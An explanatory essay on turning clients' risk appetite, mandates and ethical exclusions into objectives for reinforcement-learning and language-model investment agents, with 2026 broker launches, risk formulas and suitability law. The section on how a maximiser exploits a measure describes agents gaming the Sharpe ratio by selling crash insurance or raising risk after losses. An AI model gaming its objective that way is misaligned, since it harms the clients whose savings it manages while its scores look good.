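# Specifying risk appetite, mandates and ethical limits for machine-learned investment agents

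## What an investment agent is asked to do

An investment agent is software that recommends or executes investments for a client and chooses its actions using a learned policy or a language model. The client may be an individual saver or a pension fund. Either way, somebody has to tell the software how much risk to take, which rules to follow and which investments the client objects to on principle. People state these wishes in ordinary language, and much of the difficulty lies in translating them into the quantities and lists that software needs.

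Suppose a client writes, "Grow my savings, but nothing too risky, and no tobacco." A human adviser would ask what the client meant, and software cannot place an order until each part of the request is defined in terms it can compute. "Grow" needs a time horizon and a measure of success, since beating inflation over twenty years and having more cash by next summer call for different portfolios. "Nothing too risky" might rule out every volatile holding or only a volatile portfolio overall. These differ because a stable portfolio can include a small amount of a volatile share. Risk might mean monthly swings, the chance of ending with less than the starting sum, or the worst fall the client could watch without selling. "No tobacco" excludes a cigarette maker, but it may or may not exclude a supermarket that sells cigarettes or a broad index fund with half a percent in tobacco companies. The instruction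 also leaves open how much return the client would give up if the exclusion lowers the expected return.

### Appetite, capacity, mandate and ethical constraint

The client's sentence combines several kinds of wish that need separate treatment. Risk appetite is how much risk a client is willing to take for a higher expected return. Risk capacity is how much loss the client can bear given wealth, income, horizon and need for cash. The two can easily differ. A retired man who enjoys speculation but lives off his portfolio has a high appetite and low capacity, while a well-paid thirty-year-old who loses sleep over a 5% fall has a low appetite and high capacity.

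Appetite is subjective, and clients may not know their own until a market falls. Many of the inputs to capacity are also forecasts and judgements, though capacity seems more objective. They include how secure the client's job is, whether the family would help in a bad year, and which spending the client could cut.

A mandate is the set of written objectives, limits and prohibitions under which a manager must run a portfolio. Institutions usually put theirs in an investment policy statement. A written mandate still leaves much open to interpretation. Two competent managers could hold very different portfolios under "moderate growth with limited downside" and both claim to comply. Even numerical limits can be ambiguous. If the limit is 5% in any one company, and a 4% holding rises in price until it makes up 6% of the portfolio, a strict reader would call this a breach, but a lenient one would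 accept it as the result of a good investment.

An ethical constraint comes from the client's values, whatever its effect on the client's wealth. People disagree about which businesses are wrong, and those who agree on that still disagree about how much involvement counts. Two clients might also give the same instruction, "no tobacco", when one would avoid it only if doing so cost little and the other would refuse it at any price.

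### Three kinds of agent

The oldest and simplest design is the robo-adviser, an automated service that assigns and manages portfolios using information from the client. Typically, the client fills in a questionnaire about age, income, investment horizon and reactions to loss, and the service turns the answers into a score that determines which of a handful of ready-made portfolios the client gets. A robo-adviser that follows fixed rules barely counts as an agent under the definition above, but it is predictable, since the same answers lead to the same portfolio. However, clients can express only the preferences the form covers, so a client who objects to tobacco cannot say so if the form has no question about it.

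Reinforcement learning works quite differently. In this branch of machine learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest numerical score. Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay (2024), in *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance*, surveyed 167 publications that apply it to trading, portfolio management and related problems. The cycle is easiest to follow with a small portfolio. Take a client with $10,000 split between a share fund and a cash deposit:

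1. At the start of a month the agent receives the *state*, a description of the situation: the current split, recent returns, perhaps interest rates.
2. It selects an *action*, such as raising the share fund from 50% to 60% of the money.
3. Prices move. At the end of the month the agent receives a new state and a *reward*, a single number that scores the result.
4. The cycle repeats, which produces a chain of states, actions and rewards: S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on.

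The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy over many historical or simulated months to raise the agent's expected total reward. The client's wishes affect this process only through the reward and the list of actions the designer allows.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of reward affects the agent's behaviour. Suppose the designer uses the month's return as the reward. The share fund gains 6% or loses 4% with equal probability, an average of 1%, and the deposit pays a certain 0.3%. If a fraction w of the money is in the fund, the expected reward is 1% × w + 0.3% × (1 − w), or 0.3% + 0.7% × w. Without borrowing, this is largest when w equals 1. An agent that learned its task perfectly would therefore put all the client's savings into shares, and the instruction "nothing too risky" would have no effect.

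A more sophisticated reward does not necessarily fix this. Pippas and colleagues mention the Sharpe ratio as one option, which divides the return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of returns. In the example, the portfolio's extra return is 0.7% × w and its standard deviation is 5% × w, so the ratio is 0.14 for every w above zero. Maximising it therefore gives no basis for choosing between 10% and 100% in shares. The designer still needs a number for how cautious this client is. According to the survey, some researchers avoid the issue by assuming an investor with no risk aversion, who then invests everything.

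The language-model agent is the newest of these designs, and it takes instructions in plain words. The *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure* from Public, an American online broker, describes the process there. The client types an instruction, and the model interprets it, prompts the client for details if needed, and then shows the proposed transactions on confirmation screens. Once the client approves, Public's brokerage arm executes the transactions and repeats them whenever the conditions recur. Other brokers let customers connect an outside model, such as Anthropic's Claude, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to other software.

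Such an agent can follow an instruction like "no tobacco" even if no one designed a setting for it. The same flexibility lets it act on instructions that leave out important details, and the assumptions it makes in their place may not be neutral. A working paper distributed by the National Bureau of Economic Research tested what AI models recommend when someone asks for a general investment strategy. According to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, the models favoured concentrated portfolios, stocks with high valuations and the companies with the most media coverage. This suggests that a client who forgot to mention risk would not get a cautious, moderate strategy.

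### When the objective is wrong

Misspecification is the gap between the objective given to an agent and what the client wants. It differs from incompetence. The agent that moved everything into shares calculated correctly, and better training would only have led it to the wrong portfolio faster. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 regulatory report that poorly designed reward functions could lead an agent to optimise towards decisions that harm the investor, according to an article by the comparison site Finder on Boston 25 News.

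A language-model agent may have no reward formula written for the individual client, but it can still pursue something other than what the client wants. The model may misinterpret the client's words, or it may interpret them correctly when they poorly describe what the client wanted. A confirmation screen helps catch misinterpretation if the client can understand it, but does little when the client's instructions were themselves a poor description.

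One response is preference learning, which estimates what someone wants from their answers, choices or ratings instead of asking a client or programmer to write down the objective. A client might choose between pairs of portfolios, one with a higher average return and the other with a smaller possible loss. After enough choices, a statistical model can estimate how much return the client would give up for safety. If people choose carelessly, or choose differently when real money is at stake, the learned objective will still be misspecified.

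### Retail agents in 2026

These questions became practical for small investors in the spring of 2026, when several brokers opened customer accounts to language-model agents. The broker Public began rolling out its own agents on 31 March (Dharap, *Public Introduces AI Agents for Automated Portfolio Management*, 2026). On 10 April, Moomoo, a broker with customers in the United States and several Asian markets, announced a tool in Malaysia that turns plain-language instructions into trading strategies (Moomoo, 2026). *Moomoo Joins the Agentic Investing Club, a Month Behind eToro* (Chmiel, 2026) covered a wider launch on 23 April.

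The American trading app Robinhood (2026) followed on 27 May with a trial version limited to equities. Customers connect their own agent to a separate account, and the agent can access only the money they deposit there. The crypto exchange Coinbase joined on 11 June. Its agents could trade cryptocurrencies and derivatives from the start, either in an isolated portfolio or from the customer's main balance, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By September Robinhood had also put agents in its app, so customers no longer needed to bring their own.

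The number of people using these services is much less clear. On a call with investors in late October, Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said that adoption was accelerating and that customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts. That is roughly 0.06% of the company's total platform assets, which were nearly $400 billion according to the transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The dollar total doesn't show how many of Robinhood's 28.7 million funded customers (a count from Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump*) have tried an agent. Moomoo advertises more than 29 million investors, but that figure covers its whole business. Its American chief executive, Neil McDonald, told the Wall Street Journal that agents could execute some 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of 2026. That is a forecast from someone selling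 the product, and a few very active agents could produce a lot of volume. Coinbase's launch post contains no user count.

The companies' own sample requests leave some judgments to the agent. In November 2025, Public announced AI-built stock indexes, a forerunner of its agents. One sample request, reported in Axios' *Public launches AI-powered brokerage* (2025), was for stocks below a certain price-to-earnings ratio that were also "tariff resistant". Anyone can check the ratio with a calculator, but whether a stock is tariff resistant is a matter of opinion about supply chains and trade policy. Robinhood suggests that an investor who believes in semiconductors could have an agent rebalance "toward the strongest opportunities", which leaves the agent to decide what counts as strong.

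Coinbase offers a more exact example, in which a client asks for a gradual move to 60% bitcoin, 20% ether and 20% solana, with orders to buy if the market drops by 5%, 10% or 15%. But the client has not said which price the drop is measured from, or what should happen if the market rises for six months and the orders never fill. The instruction could then be read as leaving the money in cash or as giving up waiting and buying.

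Realtid's *Nu kommer framtidens börshandel*, a Swedish article that draws on reporting by CNBC, says a central difficulty for firms building these agents is translating an investor's goals into concrete decisions. It adds that terms such as "high risk" and "aggressive growth" can be read in several ways, which makes unintended trades more likely. The article does not attribute the remark to a named firm or executive, so it is weak evidence of what any one company believes, weaker than the brokers' legal terms.

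### Who bears the loss

Robinhood warns customers that agents can "misinterpret instructions" and may behave in unexpected ways. The company does not supervise or audit the agents that customers connect, and under its terms customers "assume all risk for orders placed by" their AI agents.

Public built its own tool, but its terms are much the same. In its launch text, which appears in FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, the company promises that "your Agent only ever does what you tell it to do". In its disclosure, Public states that the tool does not account for a client's individual goals or risk aversion when it generates its outputs. Both statements can be true because an agent can carry out a confirmed instruction exactly and still be wrong for the person who confirmed it. Public makes the client solely responsible for judging whether a strategy is suitable,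 both at the start and as circumstances change. Once activated, the agent gives no advance notice of a trade, and nobody can reverse a completed trade.

Finder compared the public disclosures of Robinhood, Public, Coinbase, SoFi and Webull and found that all five place investment risk on the customer. Coinbase, for example, tells customers that they assume full responsibility for their own trading activity. This holds even for Coinbase Advisor, a separate service that is registered with American regulators as an investment adviser and needs the customer's approval before it acts. Moomoo, which Finder did not review, does not assign liability in its launch announcement, but it warns that losses can come faster with algorithmic trading and describes the user as the final authority over every transaction. Its system starts with simulated money by default.

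In the United States, account insurance does not cover an unwanted purchase in an account at a solvent broker. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer when a broker fails and assets go missing, but it does not cover a fall in an investment's value or claims that arise from bad advice.

A separate account is probably the most useful protection on offer. A customer who deposits $2,000 for an agent to trade in ordinary shares, without borrowing, can lose at most $2,000, even if the agent misreads the instructions. The deposit is in effect a crude statement of risk capacity, but it does not specify risk appetite or ethical limits such as avoiding tobacco. It also protects the customer only if the account is separate and losses cannot exceed the deposit. Finder found no separate account described in Webull's disclosures, and Public warns that losses may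 exceed the principal invested.

When Finder wrote, American regulators had not publicly settled whether brokers can legally leave so much to the customer. On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They pointed out that a model without proper context may not account for an investor's risk tolerance, horizon or need for cash. They also asked whether a customer's choice of a third-party agent relieves the broker of any existing duties, and requested answers by 31 July. Finder knew of no public reply.

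## Writing risk appetite as a formula

Neither plain return nor the Sharpe ratio reflects how cautious a client is, so the designer has to write that caution into the objective. Economists and fund managers have several formulas for this, and each captures some client preferences and omits others. Some also have flaws that appear only when software maximises them.

### Expected utility

Economists usually start with *utility*, a number for how much a level of wealth is worth to the client. If W is the client's wealth at the end of the investment period and U(W) is its utility, the client should prefer the portfolio with the highest expected utility, E[U(W)], which is the probability-weighted average of U(W) over all possible outcomes. A cautious client's utility curve flattens as wealth rises, so losing $20,000 lowers utility by more than gaining $20,000 raises it.

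Two curves turn up constantly. The first has constant absolute risk aversion:

U(W) = −e^(−aW)

Here e is about 2.718 and a is a positive number that sets the client's caution. A client with this curve who puts $40,000 of her $100,000 in shares would still put in $40,000 if she inherited a million. The algebra is convenient, but it describes few real savers. The second curve has constant relative risk aversion, which means that the client keeps the same percentage in shares at any level of wealth:

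U(W) = W^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

In this expression, γ is the risk-aversion coefficient, and a higher γ means more caution. When γ is exactly 1, the natural logarithm of W replaces the expression.

Suppose a client with $100,000 faces a coin toss that will either add 20% or take 20% away. With γ = 2, the expected utility of the toss is −½ × (1/120,000 + 1/80,000), which equals the utility of a certain $96,000, so the client would pay up to $4,000 to avoid the toss. That amount rises to about $5,900 with γ = 3 and about $10,350 with γ = 6.

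This second curve represents a preference for growing wealth without risking ruin. For any γ of 1 or more, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so no gain can make up for even a small chance of losing everything. But the curve scores only final wealth, so a client who loses half her savings in year three and ends the decade rich gets the same score as one who reaches the same final wealth through steady growth. W should also cover more than the portfolio. A teacher with a secure pension and a freelancer without one may share the same γ and still need different portfolios, because their risk capacity differs.

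### From γ to a share in stocks

Harry Markowitz's mean-variance approach, from 1952, skips the utility curve and scores the portfolio's return R directly. In the version that uses γ, the score is:

E[R] − (γ/2) × Var[R]

Var[R] is the variance, the average squared distance of R from its mean. Take a client who splits her money between a stock fund and cash, with a fraction w in the fund. Cash pays interest r. The fund has an expected excess return μ, which is its expected return above cash, and a volatility σ, the standard deviation of its yearly returns. The score becomes r + wμ − (γ/2)w²σ². Raising w slightly adds μ for each unit of w and costs γwσ², so the best share is the one at which the two are equal:

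w = μ / (γσ²)

Robert Merton reached the same formula in 1969 for an investor with constant relative risk aversion who can trade continuously. With an expected excess return of 5% and volatility of 18%, it gives these portfolios:

| γ | Share in stocks | Loss on $100,000 if stocks fall 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | $31,000 |
| 3 | 51% | $21,000 |
| 6 | 26% | $10,000 |

If a designer sets γ at 2 for a client whose true value is 3, the client will hold nearly $26,000 too much stock for every $100,000 she owns. The estimate of γ therefore needs to be accurate, whether it comes from the client's answers or from her existing portfolio.

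The average yearly return, μ, is uncertain too, as well as the client's γ. With volatility of 18%, even fifty years of data leave a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points on μ. Its true value could plausibly be 2.5% or 7.5%, and for a client with γ = 3 those values imply 26% or 77% in stocks. An agent that has the right γ but the wrong μ can therefore choose the same bad portfolio as one that has γ wrong.

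Differences in notation can cause mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Halperin, Kolm and Ritter, 2025), a guide for investment practitioners, defines the penalty as a coefficient times the variance, without the factor of one half. A programmer who wants γ = 3 and enters 3 as that coefficient gets an agent that behaves as if γ were 6 and holds 26% in stocks. The symbol γ can also cause confusion, because in that guide, as in most of the reinforcement learning literature, it stands for the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

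Mean-variance suits a client who wants returns to stay close to their average. Its known drawback, as Halperin and colleagues point out, is that variance penalises gains as well as losses. If the average monthly return is 1%, a month of +12% counts as just as risky as a month of −10%. Most clients who say "nothing too risky" would not expect their agent to avoid large gains.

### Formulas about losses

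Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at bad outcomes. Let X be the loss over a year and α a level such as 95%. Value at risk, VaR(α), is the loss that X stays within with probability α. CVaR is then the average of the losses at least that large:

CVaR(α) = E[X | X ≥ VaR(α)]

If an agent simulates a portfolio for 100 years and the five worst years lose 15%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 45%, its estimate of CVaR at the 95% level is their average, 24%. CVaR suits a client who says she cannot afford a disaster. It leaves out the other 95 years, so a designer has to combine it with a measure of return, or the agent will hold cash. The estimate also rests on little data, since ten years of monthly returns contain only six months in the worst 5%.

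The CVaR level is easy to misread because two conventions are common. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Allocation* (Sinha, 2024), a master's thesis from Delft, uses both. It defines α so that 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of cases, but later describes results for the worst 5% of runs as CVaR at the 5% level. A designer who confuses the two will train the agent on the average of the worst 95% of outcomes, which is barely cautious.

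Maximum drawdown, the largest percentage fall from a peak to a later low, comes closest to the way many clients talk about risk. If P is the portfolio's value at time t and M is its highest value up to then, maximum drawdown is the largest value of (M − P)/M over the period. A portfolio that goes from $100,000 to $140,000, down to $105,000 and up to $150,000 has a maximum drawdown of 25%, although it never fell below its starting value. The measure suits a client who knows the largest fall she could watch without selling. However, it treats a 25% fall that lasts three weeks the same as one that lasts eight years. It also can't decrease as a fund's record gets longer, so a fund with a twenty-year record will tend to look riskier than a two-year-old fund with the same strategy.

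In the same notation, the Sharpe ratio is:

S = E[R − r] / SD[R − r]

The Sharpe ratio S of the stock fund above is 5/18, or about 0.28. This ratio suits an investor who wants to be well paid for whatever risk they take. The stock-share formula can also be written as w = S/(γσ). A designer can then use S to compare funds and γ to set how much of the chosen fund to buy.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between gambles. Its value function applies to x, the gain or loss relative to a reference point, and with the estimates they published in 1992 it reads:

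v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The factor 2.25 measures loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases. It accounts for the dread of small losses, which utility of total wealth can't explain, because a loss of $200 hardly changes the wealth of someone with $100,000. But the formula doesn't specify the reference point from which gains and losses are measured. This could be the purchase price, the balance on last month's statement or the highest balance the client remembers, and the agent would behave differently under each.

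An agent that uses this function as its reward may gamble to recover a loss, even when the odds are against it. Suppose the client is $10,000 below her reference point, and the agent can toss a coin that either brings her back to even or loses her another $10,000. Under the formula, the toss is 92% as bad as accepting the loss, so the agent takes it. It would still take the bet if the chance of losing were 54%. (These figures ignore prospect theory's account of how people distort probabilities.) Kahneman and Tversky meant to describe behaviour of this kind, and many clients would not want to pay for software that imitates it.

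### Rewards that arrive one step at a time

A learning agent may not be able to maximise the formula its designer chooses. Reinforcement learning grew out of dynamic programming, which solves long problems one step at a time. Halperin and colleagues explain that this method relies on the total reward being a sum of the rewards at each step. The value of a position today is today's reward plus the value of the position it leads to. Standard training also maximises only the average of that sum, so it is risk-neutral unless the designer puts risk into the reward.

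A Sharpe ratio or a drawdown is calculated from a whole series of returns and doesn't divide naturally into monthly parts. If a portfolio has excess returns of 1%, 1.2% and 0.8% in three months, its monthly Sharpe ratio is about 6.1. If it then gains 5% in the fourth month, the ratio drops to about 1.2, because the standard deviation rises much faster than the mean. In a more volatile portfolio, the same gain could have raised the ratio. The effect of one month's return on the ratio therefore depends on the returns in all the other months.

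One response is to state one objective and train on another. Théate and Ernst (2020), in *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading*, named the Sharpe ratio as their agent's core objective but trained it on daily returns, with later returns counting for less. They acknowledged that this was only a relaxation of the real goal. The agent also had only two choices, to buy as many shares as its cash allowed or to bet against the stock on a similar scale, so it could not have acted on a moderate appetite for risk even with a perfect objective.

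An older solution dates from the late 1990s. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, trained agents on the *differential Sharpe ratio*, which estimates how much the latest return changes the Sharpe ratio. The agent keeps two running averages, A for returns and B for squared returns. After each return R it updates them by a small fraction η of the difference, so A becomes A + η(R − A) and B becomes B + η(R² − B). Working out the effect on the ratio for a small η gives the reward:

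D = [B × (R − A) − ½ × A × (R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

This reward is calculated each month, so the agent can learn from it as the data arrive. It also keeps the Sharpe ratio's oddities, such as penalising very large gains. If the average return so far is 1% and the standard deviation is 2%, a 3% month gives a reward of 1.0 and a 5% month gives 1.25. The reward falls for larger gains and turns negative above about 9.5%, so a 12% month scores −1.8.

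Moody and Saffell tested the method on monthly data for the S&P 500 index of large American companies, holding back the years 1970 to 1994 for testing. The agent could bet on or against the index and paid 0.5% per transaction. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 0.83, compared with 0.34 for buying and holding the index. Much of the advantage came from avoiding a few large falls, such as those of 1974 and 1987, so the result depends on a handful of decisions in one market.

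*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact solution. At each step, the agent receives the change in the measure since the previous step. If the Sharpe ratio of the path moves from 0.4 to 0.5, the reward is 0.1. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the Sharpe ratio of the full path. The state has to include enough history to calculate the next change. The Sharpe ratio needs three extra numbers: the mean return so far, the mean squared return so far and the number of periods. The same method would work for drawdown if the state included the current value, the peak so far and the worst fall so far.

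The extra history changes which action is best, as a small example in the paper shows. The goal is to maximise the lower of two rewards. The first is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the second, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 90% and −2 otherwise. After a first reward of 1, the gamble is better because the safe choice always lowers the minimum to 0. After −1, the safe choice is better because a good second reward can no longer help. An agent that remembers the first reward averages −0.15, while an earlier method without this memory settled on a policy that averages −0.5.

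The results were less encouraging in the portfolio test, where agents allocated money across eleven sector indices of the S&P 500 between 2006 and 2021. Each agent trained on five years of data. The researchers used the following year to select the best agent and the year after that to test it, and they repeated this for ten periods. In the training years, the exact method reached an average Sharpe ratio of 13.33, against 10.51 for the differential version. In the selection years the figures were 1.35 and 1.43, and in the test years 0.51 and 0.53. The exact method was therefore better at optimising the Sharpe ratio in training, but it didn't give the investor a better result afterwards. Nägele and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the agents learned patterns specific to their training years. They expect the exact method to do better once realistic market simulators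 solve that problem, but their results don't show this yet.

Neither method contains a setting for the client's caution. In the differential Sharpe ratio, η controls only how quickly the agent forgets. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, tried to leave room for the client with a composite reward:

Reward = w₁ × annual return − w₂ × downside risk + w₃ × differential return + w₄ × Treynor ratio

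Downside risk is the square root of the average squared loss, with gains counted as zero. The last two terms use β, which measures how far the portfolio tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Differential return is the average return above a benchmark divided by β, and the Treynor ratio is the annual return above cash divided by β.

According to the paper, the four weights let practitioners encode different investors' preferences. The designer sets them, and the researchers tested combinations by training an agent on each and comparing the results on historical data. This finds weights that would have worked well in the past, but it can't determine whether a particular retired client should have w₂ at 0.2 or 0.5, and no client could say either. γ at least gave the designer one number with a meaning, such as the price of avoiding a coin toss. The composite reward has four numbers, and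 their effect also depends on how the designer scales each term.

Dividing by β also causes a problem when β is negative. Srivastava and colleagues show that their reward rises with expected return and stays within bounds, but they assume that β is positive and not too close to zero. That is reasonable for an ordinary share, but their agent could bet against stocks, and a portfolio that does so can have a negative β. If β is −0.5 and the portfolio earns 5% less than cash, the Treynor ratio is −5% divided by −0.5, or +10%, so that term would reward the agent for doing worse than cash. The paper reports good results on a few well-known shares, including NVIDIA and Costco, but these were picked from among the winners of recent years, so they are weak evidence about the reward. The paper also doesn't give the weights that produced these results.

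Even a formula with one clear setting for caution may not control what the agent does. Sinha trained agents to minimise CVaR at different levels, first in a simulated market with three assets, where the riskier assets had higher returns in proportion to their volatility. The setting worked in this market, with agents putting most of the money in the riskiest asset at the less cautious levels and spreading it roughly equally at the most cautious level. When Sinha repeated the experiment with ten American shares over a test period of about two years, the pattern disappeared. The most cautious agent had a maximum drawdown of 8.3%, compared with 7.0% and 7.2% for the two less cautious ones and 6.2% for an ordinary agent with no risk setting. This is a single thesis with a short test, but Sinha had a thousand training histories from the simulation and only one from the real market, and every designer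 of an investment agent faces the same shortage of real histories.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

Several risk formulas are also *time-inconsistent*, meaning that a plan that is best today stops being best later, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Suppose the agent's score is expected profit minus 0.05 times the variance of profit, with profit measured in thousands of dollars. In the first year, the portfolio gains or loses 10 with equal probability. In the second year, the agent can take a bet that wins 6 or loses 4 with equal probability.

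On its own, the bet has a mean of 1 and a variance of 25. Its score is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, so the agent should refuse it. From the start, though, the best plan is to take the bet after a first-year loss and refuse it after a gain. That plan has a mean of 0.5, a variance of 102.75 and a score of about −4.6, compared with −5 for never betting. After a loss, the bet moves the average outcome closer to the outcome after a gain, which offsets most of the variance it adds.

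Once the first coin toss has been lost, it contributes nothing to the remaining variance, so the bet is again worth −0.25 and the agent refuses it. This departs from the plan the client agreed to, and it isn't obvious which plan she wanted. Holding the agent to the original plan means taking a bet that looks bad when the time comes, but letting it recalculate means she never gets the portfolio whose risk she approved.

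CVaR of final wealth has the same defect. Sinha avoids it by applying the risk measure at each step to the immediate cost plus the risk of everything that follows. Plans made this way stay consistent, but the measure is no longer the CVaR of final wealth. A client may have agreed to a limit on the worst 5% of ten-year outcomes. An agent that considers the worst 5% of each month, and within those cases the worst 5% of the next month, follows a far more cautious rule, and its results no longer correspond to the limit she agreed to.

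Expected utility of final wealth does not have this problem, because after a loss the agent still prefers what it had planned to do in that case. This is a good argument for using γ, even though it is hard to measure.

### How a maximiser exploits a measure

A measure that compares ordinary funds fairly can still be a poor target for an agent. An agent that maximises the measure will favour any strategy that scores well, including those a client would consider unethical. The risk of a rare disaster is especially easy to miss in a score calculated from past returns.

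Suppose a strategy earns 1% a month above cash but has a 1% chance each month of losing 30%, and ordinary noise adds a monthly standard deviation of 0.5%. The probability of 24 months without a crash is 0.99^24, or about 79%. In such a record, the monthly Sharpe ratio is about 1/0.5 = 2, or about 6.9 a year after multiplying by the square root of 12. Including crashes, the average monthly excess return is 0.69% and the standard deviation is about 3.1%, so the yearly Sharpe ratio is about 0.8. An investor who relied on a two-year record would therefore have about a 79% chance of overestimating the Sharpe ratio roughly ninefold.

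*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) describes an imaginary analyst with perfect foresight within each industry, who always buys the half of its companies that will do better over the year and bets against the other half. On American data from 1981 to 1999, this analyst never has a losing year and earns about 64% a year in a typical industry. Combining the industries gives a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, because the gains vary in size from year to year. A crash-prone strategy with a lucky record can have a higher Sharpe ratio than this.

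The same paper shows how to maximise the Sharpe ratio without any skill. The manager gives up the largest gains, which raise the standard deviation too much for the return they add, and accepts rare large losses in exchange for steady income. Selling options can achieve both. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, which insures against a fall, and a call option gives the right to buy at a fixed price. A manager who sells both kinds, at prices well away from the current one, collects regular premiums and pays out only after large price moves.

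How high the ratio can go depends on the gap between real probabilities and market prices. If pᵢ is the true probability of outcome i, and qᵢ is the probability implied by market prices, the highest Sharpe ratio S that anyone can reach without forecasting skill satisfies:

S² = Σ (qᵢ² / pᵢ) − 1

The symbol Σ means the sum over all outcomes. Suppose a crash has a 1% chance in a given month but investors pay for insurance as if the chance were 3%. With only two outcomes, crash and no crash, S is about 0.20 a month or 0.7 a year, and anyone willing to sell the insurance can earn it.

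Goetzmann and colleagues retell a Wall Street Journal account of Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted in 1998 of having the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. Its method appears to have included selling put options on American share indices. The manager reportedly promised steady monthly profits in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the underlying stocks fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million.

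A manager can also exploit the ratio over time by borrowing to take more risk after a poor run. A learning agent could arrive at either strategy without anyone intending it. If its training data contain no crash, selling insurance looks like the best action. An agent that tracks its own average return, as the exact Sharpe method requires, has the information it needs to raise its risk when that average is low. The overfitting in the sector-index test shows only that agents can reach very high training scores that mean little, not that they use either strategy in practice.

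With Goetzmann and Matthew Spiegel, Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, extended the argument to a range of popular measures. They found that gaming has a substantial effect on these even when transaction costs are high, so the cost of trading offers little protection. They also identified conditions under which a manipulation-proof measure exists, meaning one whose expected value a manager cannot raise by trading without information. It resembles an average of the constant-relative-risk-aversion utility above, calculated over the return history:

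Θ = ln( average of [(1 + R)/(1 + r)]^(1−γ) ) / ((1 − γ) × Δt)

R is the portfolio's return in each period, r is the return on cash, ln is the natural logarithm and Δt is the length of a period in years. Θ is the certain yearly return above cash that would be as good as the portfolio's actual returns. Because the formula is based on utility, a 30% loss lowers Θ sharply, and a large gain never lowers it.

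With γ = 3, the formula gives the crash-prone strategy about 5.4% a year under the true odds, about 11.9% on the lucky 24-month record, and about −15% on a record with one crash. The measure removes the incentive to trade just to raise the score, but it can't reveal a risk that has never appeared in the data. An agent trained on a calm period will still underestimate crashes.

Tying the provider's pay to results does not solve this either. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers without any special information can exploit every payment scheme that aims to reward superior performance. They can collect a sizeable part of the fees meant for skilled managers even if the client delays payment, claws back bonuses or imposes penalties for poor results.

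The manipulation-proof formula also needs a value for γ, which can determine whether the client should invest or stay in cash. At γ = 3, the crash-prone strategy is worth 5.4% a year more than cash. At γ = 6, it is worth about 0.4% a year less.

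## Asking investors how much risk they want

A designer who has chosen a formula still needs the client's γ, and usually gets it by asking her. Firms that give advice also have a legal duty to ask. Under the suitability requirement, their advice must fit a client's objectives, circumstances and tolerance for risk, so they must learn about these before recommending anything.

### What advisers have to find out

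In the European Union, MiFID II, the main law on investment services, covers firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios, including through software. These firms must collect information about the client's knowledge and experience, her financial situation (including her ability to bear losses) and her objectives (including her risk tolerance). They therefore record her capacity for risk separately from her appetite for it.

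The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, cautions firms against relying on clients' self-assessment in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023). Under the guidelines, a firm should ask what loss a client would accept over a given period, rather than whether she feels comfortable with risk. It should also read her answers together and contact her about contradictions, such as a cautious profile combined with ambitious return targets. An online questionnaire can alert the client when her answers conflict or flag them for staff to follow up.

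Under these guidelines, a firm cannot use a disclaimer or a signed agreement to limit its responsibility for the assessment. A European firm that gave advice would still be responsible even if its terms, like those of the American brokers, left the customer to judge suitability.

The EU came close to changing these rules in 2026. The European Commission's *Request to ESMA for technical advice on the implementation of the amendments* (2026) explains that a new directive would have limited the assessment to necessary information and given more attention to diversification and the ability to bear losses. It would also have created "simple advice" on low-cost, well-diversified and non-complex products, for which firms could skip the questions about knowledge and experience. Negotiators agreed the text in December 2025, but the European Parliament rejected it by 300 votes to 286 on 12 November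 2026, according to the Irish law firm William Fry's *Parliament Rejects RIS Directive, Backs PRIIPs Amendment* (2026). Members can still propose amendments before another vote. Until then, the existing suitability rules apply.

American law treats investment advisers and brokers differently. An adviser has a fiduciary duty to act in the client's best interest, which includes a duty of care. In its interpretation of that duty (Federal Register, 2019), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) says that an adviser to a retail client should at least make a reasonable inquiry into her financial situation, sophistication, experience and goals. The adviser should also consider whether it is recommending an investment only to clients who "can and are willing to tolerate" its risks. After making a reasonable inquiry, the adviser can generally rely on what the client says about her finances, whereas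 ESMA expects firms to take steps to check it.

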